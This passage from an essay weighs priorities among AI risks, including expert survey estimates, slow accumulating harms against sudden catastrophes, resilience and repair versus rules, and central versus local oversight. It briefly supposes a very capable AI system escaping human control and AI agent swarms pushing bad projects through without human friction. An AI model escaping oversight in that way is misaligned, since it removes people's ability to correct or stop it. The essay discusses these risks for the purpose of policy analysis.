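Taken at face value, the last column weakens the case for putting slow harms first. The experts expected modest efforts to remove nearly half the danger from weapons but less than a third of the danger from environmental harm. They were most optimistic about races, which is surprising given how rarely rival states have limited weapons they really wanted. The category also covers companies, so some experts may have been thinking of companies that a single government could regulate.

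Saeri and colleagues warn against treating the falls as a measure of governability alone. Experts may think some risks are easier to reduce, or that work on them has already begun, or the larger falls may reflect higher starting points. Measuring each fall as a share of the starting risk, instead of in percentage points, partly corrects for different starting points and shrinks the differences between the falls. The risk from dangerous capabilities fell by about 10 points and the risk from false information by about 6, but both falls are roughly 45% of the starting risk.

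The missing costs are a more serious problem. The study left "pragmatic" vague because a figure such as a share of national income might have steered the answers. Experts may therefore have imagined quite different policies. Suppose the efforts they imagined would cost $20 billion for dangerous capabilities and $5 billion for environmental harm. Each billion would then lower the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point for dangerous capabilities and by a full point for environmental harm, reversing the ranking.

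Comparisons between rows are also unreliable because different people rated each risk. Only 34 of the experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, and people who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it. The 95% confidence interval for concentration of power under business as usual runs from 12% to 25%, which includes the central estimate for every risk in the table. The experts were mostly from Europe and North America and had no track record of accurate forecasting. Forecasting tournaments that set a much higher threshold for catastrophe put its probability at 0.01–0.35% by 2030.

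The survey may understate slow harms because its five-year horizon leaves out anything that goes wrong after 2030, which could be most of the damage from a gradual decline. Saeri and colleagues also suspect that experts found a catastrophic attack easier to picture than a gradual catastrophe. But the severity scale counts many small losses as catastrophic if their total is large enough. PPC Land quotes an expert who imagined AI putting 200 graphic designers, each earning $50,000, out of work for a year. Together they would lose $10 million. Two million such workers would lose $100 billion, which reaches the catastrophic level even if every bank, hospital and power grid keeps working. The survey therefore estimates the chance of a very large loss but can't show whether small harms lead to collapse.

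### Five risks that stayed above 10%

Experts gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe even after mitigation: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. Weapons could kill a million people in a month, while inequality and unemployment would probably cause harm over years. Since the list includes both sudden and accumulating harms, neither camp can cite it as expert support for its position.

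The experts' personal worries were just as mixed. Each expert, whatever their specialism, could name up to three of the 24 risks as their greatest concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27%, followed by concentration of power, with 24%. (PPC Land mistakenly puts fraud and scams first.) Overreliance on AI, a typical slow harm, ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth by severity, so some experts may be worried about something the severity scale doesn't capture.

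*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's summary of the study for a wider audience, points out that most established approaches to managing risk would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable" and require action. That is a reason to do more about all five risks, but it doesn't rank them. A risk that stays high after reasonable efforts may need much more money, or it may be a poor place to spend it.

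Accumulating harms may also need a different kind of effort. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that guardrails on AI models won't fix problems such as market concentration and the replacement of workers, and that governments may need competition policy and labour protections. One expert called concentration of power the most stubborn risk, because the companies that build AI are often the best placed to profit from it.

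### Most small harms lead nowhere

A chatbot that gives tourists the wrong opening hours does harm every day, but that harm won't bring down a government, however much it accumulates. Kasirzadeh accepts in a footnote that not all social risks from AI have existential implications, and says her scenario for 2040 focuses on those that could affect whole systems. The distinction matters for budgets. If a regulator spreads $100 million evenly over 50 kinds of small harm and only five of them wear down resilience, it spends $10 million on preventing collapse.

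The regulator should choose which accumulating harms to prioritise. It can look for harms that drain a reserve people need in emergencies, that many organisations would suffer at once, or that make the next harm more likely. Wrong refusals by one city's own software probably meet none of these criteria. But if 300 cities use the same software, a bad update could cause tens of thousands of people to be wrongly refused in a week and exhaust every housing charity in the country, so the regulator should audit the supplier.

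Few regulators record recovery times, so for now they would have to choose by judgement. Even if they judged well, the reply supports only a narrower claim than the original, that a few accumulating harms may deserve priority. Regulators would still have to rank the rest by their effects on victims.

### Repair crews instead of rules

A government might do better to help society recover faster instead of searching for dangerous harms. Simons and colleagues argue that resilience suits problems that nobody can fully define, because people don't have to list every possible failure beforehand. Repair crews and spare transformers are useful whatever caused a power cut. Writing a rule for each possible cause takes years, and the next failure may have a cause that no rule covers.

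One investment in recovery could easily be cheaper than dozens of rules. This is probably the best objection to putting accumulating harms first, since someone can accept that these harms are dangerous and still recommend spending the money on recovery.

But the gain may not last. If companies know that someone else will repair the damage they cause, they have less reason to be careful. Suppose h rises from 6 to 7.2 after r has risen to 0.12. Resilience then settles at 40 again, and the government has spent $200 million for no lasting improvement. Simons and colleagues acknowledge a related complaint, that talk of resilience can shift responsibility to people downstream, who must adjust to whatever companies release. Charging the companies for the repair crews would help with both problems.

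Resilience also tends to be underfunded. Its benefits are spread so widely that no single organisation gains enough to pay for it, as Simons and colleagues note from the International AI Safety Report. A hospital that can run for a week without AI protects patients at neighbouring hospitals as well as its own, but pays for all the training itself. This is a reason for governments to fund resilience or require it.

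AI could also directly make recovery harder. Simons and colleagues point out that people in a group bring different knowledge and personalities, which creates friction that helps them notice problems and change course. A swarm of AI agents may have much less of this friction and carry a bad project through to the end. If so, a government that funds repair crews also needs rules on where people must stay involved, so the choice between rules and recovery is less clear than it looked.

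Some shocks are also too big to absorb. In the model, even a society with a perfect score of 100 has a 0.7% chance of collapse in each period, which falls only if shocks become rarer or smaller. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology for a similar reason. Biological weapons, for example, look much easier to make than to defend against.

### If very capable AI arrives soon

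Barnett and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI smarter than the smartest humans might arrive in the 2020s or 2030s. If they are right, and if such a system could escape human control, a fifteen-year programme to rebuild trust in public institutions may finish far too late to help. They would put the effort into their proposed off switch for dangerous AI development.

If each period in the model is a year, making shocks 39% rarer immediately lowers the chance of collapse to 8.2%. Cutting h to 5 or raising r to 0.12 works more slowly, because resilience takes time to build up. After five years, the chance of collapse is still 11.0% with the lower h and 10.7% with the higher r. A government that expected everything to change within five years would get less than half of the full benefit from either of these slower measures.

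Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, so the possibility that it comes early should lower the value of slow remedies, but not to zero. Suppose there is a 40% chance that it arrives first and makes a slow remedy worthless. The remedy then keeps 60% of its value, and should still take priority over a quick one if it would otherwise do at least 1.7 times as much good per dollar. If the chance were 90%, it would need to do ten times as much good. Much of the disagreement about priorities comes from different estimates of this chance.

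Remedies also vary in speed. An appeals desk can open within months, and a supplier can undo a bad update in a day. The objection is much stronger against attempts to change what people trust or how an economy distributes income.

A further reply draws on Barnett and Scher's own view that a halt might have to last for decades while researchers work out how to proceed safely. Hiring software, chatbots and trading systems would presumably stay in use during that time, and their harms would build up. Governments would also have to maintain the halt through many elections and at least a few crises, which seems harder in countries where people no longer trust inspectors or each other. Barnett and Scher rate a halt as carrying a low risk of losing control of AI, of misuse and of war, but a medium risk of bad "lock-in", such as a lasting worldwide dictatorship.

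This reply assumes that governments build the off switch in time. If very capable AI is three years away and no government can stop it, harms that take decades to accumulate are irrelevant. Anyone who firmly expects this scenario should prioritize controls on frontier models.

### One central overseer and many local ones

Kasirzadeh thinks governments should address both kinds of risk. For decisive risks, she proposes central control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict rules for developers and a coordinated response to emergencies. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole financial system. She would build both on existing institutions where possible.

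The division makes sense because each body would need different knowledge. A few companies train frontier models, so a small expert organisation could watch them all. A hospital regulator is much better placed to notice that doctors are losing skills, and a bank supervisor to notice that trading systems have become too similar. Simons and colleagues cite a similar argument for decentralisation, that people close to a failure have better information and can respond faster. On the same argument, though, decentralised markets produce too much of what harms society, so local bodies would need powers of their own and couldn't leave everything to companies.

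Kasirzadeh also wants to fix what she calls "the risk fragmentation problem", in which separate groups assess social, catastrophic and existential risks with separate methods, and dangers build up unnoticed between them. Her network could reproduce the problem if its members didn't share enough information. Suppose 40 agencies each see three failures a month from the same AI model, and each investigates only when it sees five. None of them would investigate, although the model was causing 120 failures a month. Someone has to add up the failures by model centrally, even though the risk is accumulative.

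Some decisive risks, on the other hand, need local work. Once somebody has published a model that helps people attack power grids, it is too late for an international inspector at the developer's data centre to help, and hundreds of utilities have to fix their own software. Governments would do better to assign each task to whoever has the information and power to act than to divide tasks by the kind of catastrophe they might prevent.

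Regulators also need the power to act on what monitoring finds. A financial regulator that sees danger building up can make banks hold more capital. Kasirzadeh describes bodies that would detect when disruptions were approaching a critical threshold, but she says much less about what those bodies could order anyone to do. A hospital regulator, for example, could have the power to make a hospital retrain its doctors whenever their unaided scores fell for two years in a row.

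The local tier would be easier to set up. Any country can start it alone, with agencies it already has, whereas a nuclear-style regime needs rival states to cooperate. That is a practical reason to begin with the local tier, but it doesn't mean that most of the money should go there. In the model, central oversight makes shocks rarer, while local bodies reduce harm and speed up recovery, and the best split between them depends on costs that nobody knows. If the local bodies recorded what each repair cost and how long it took, governments would have some real figures to put in the table.
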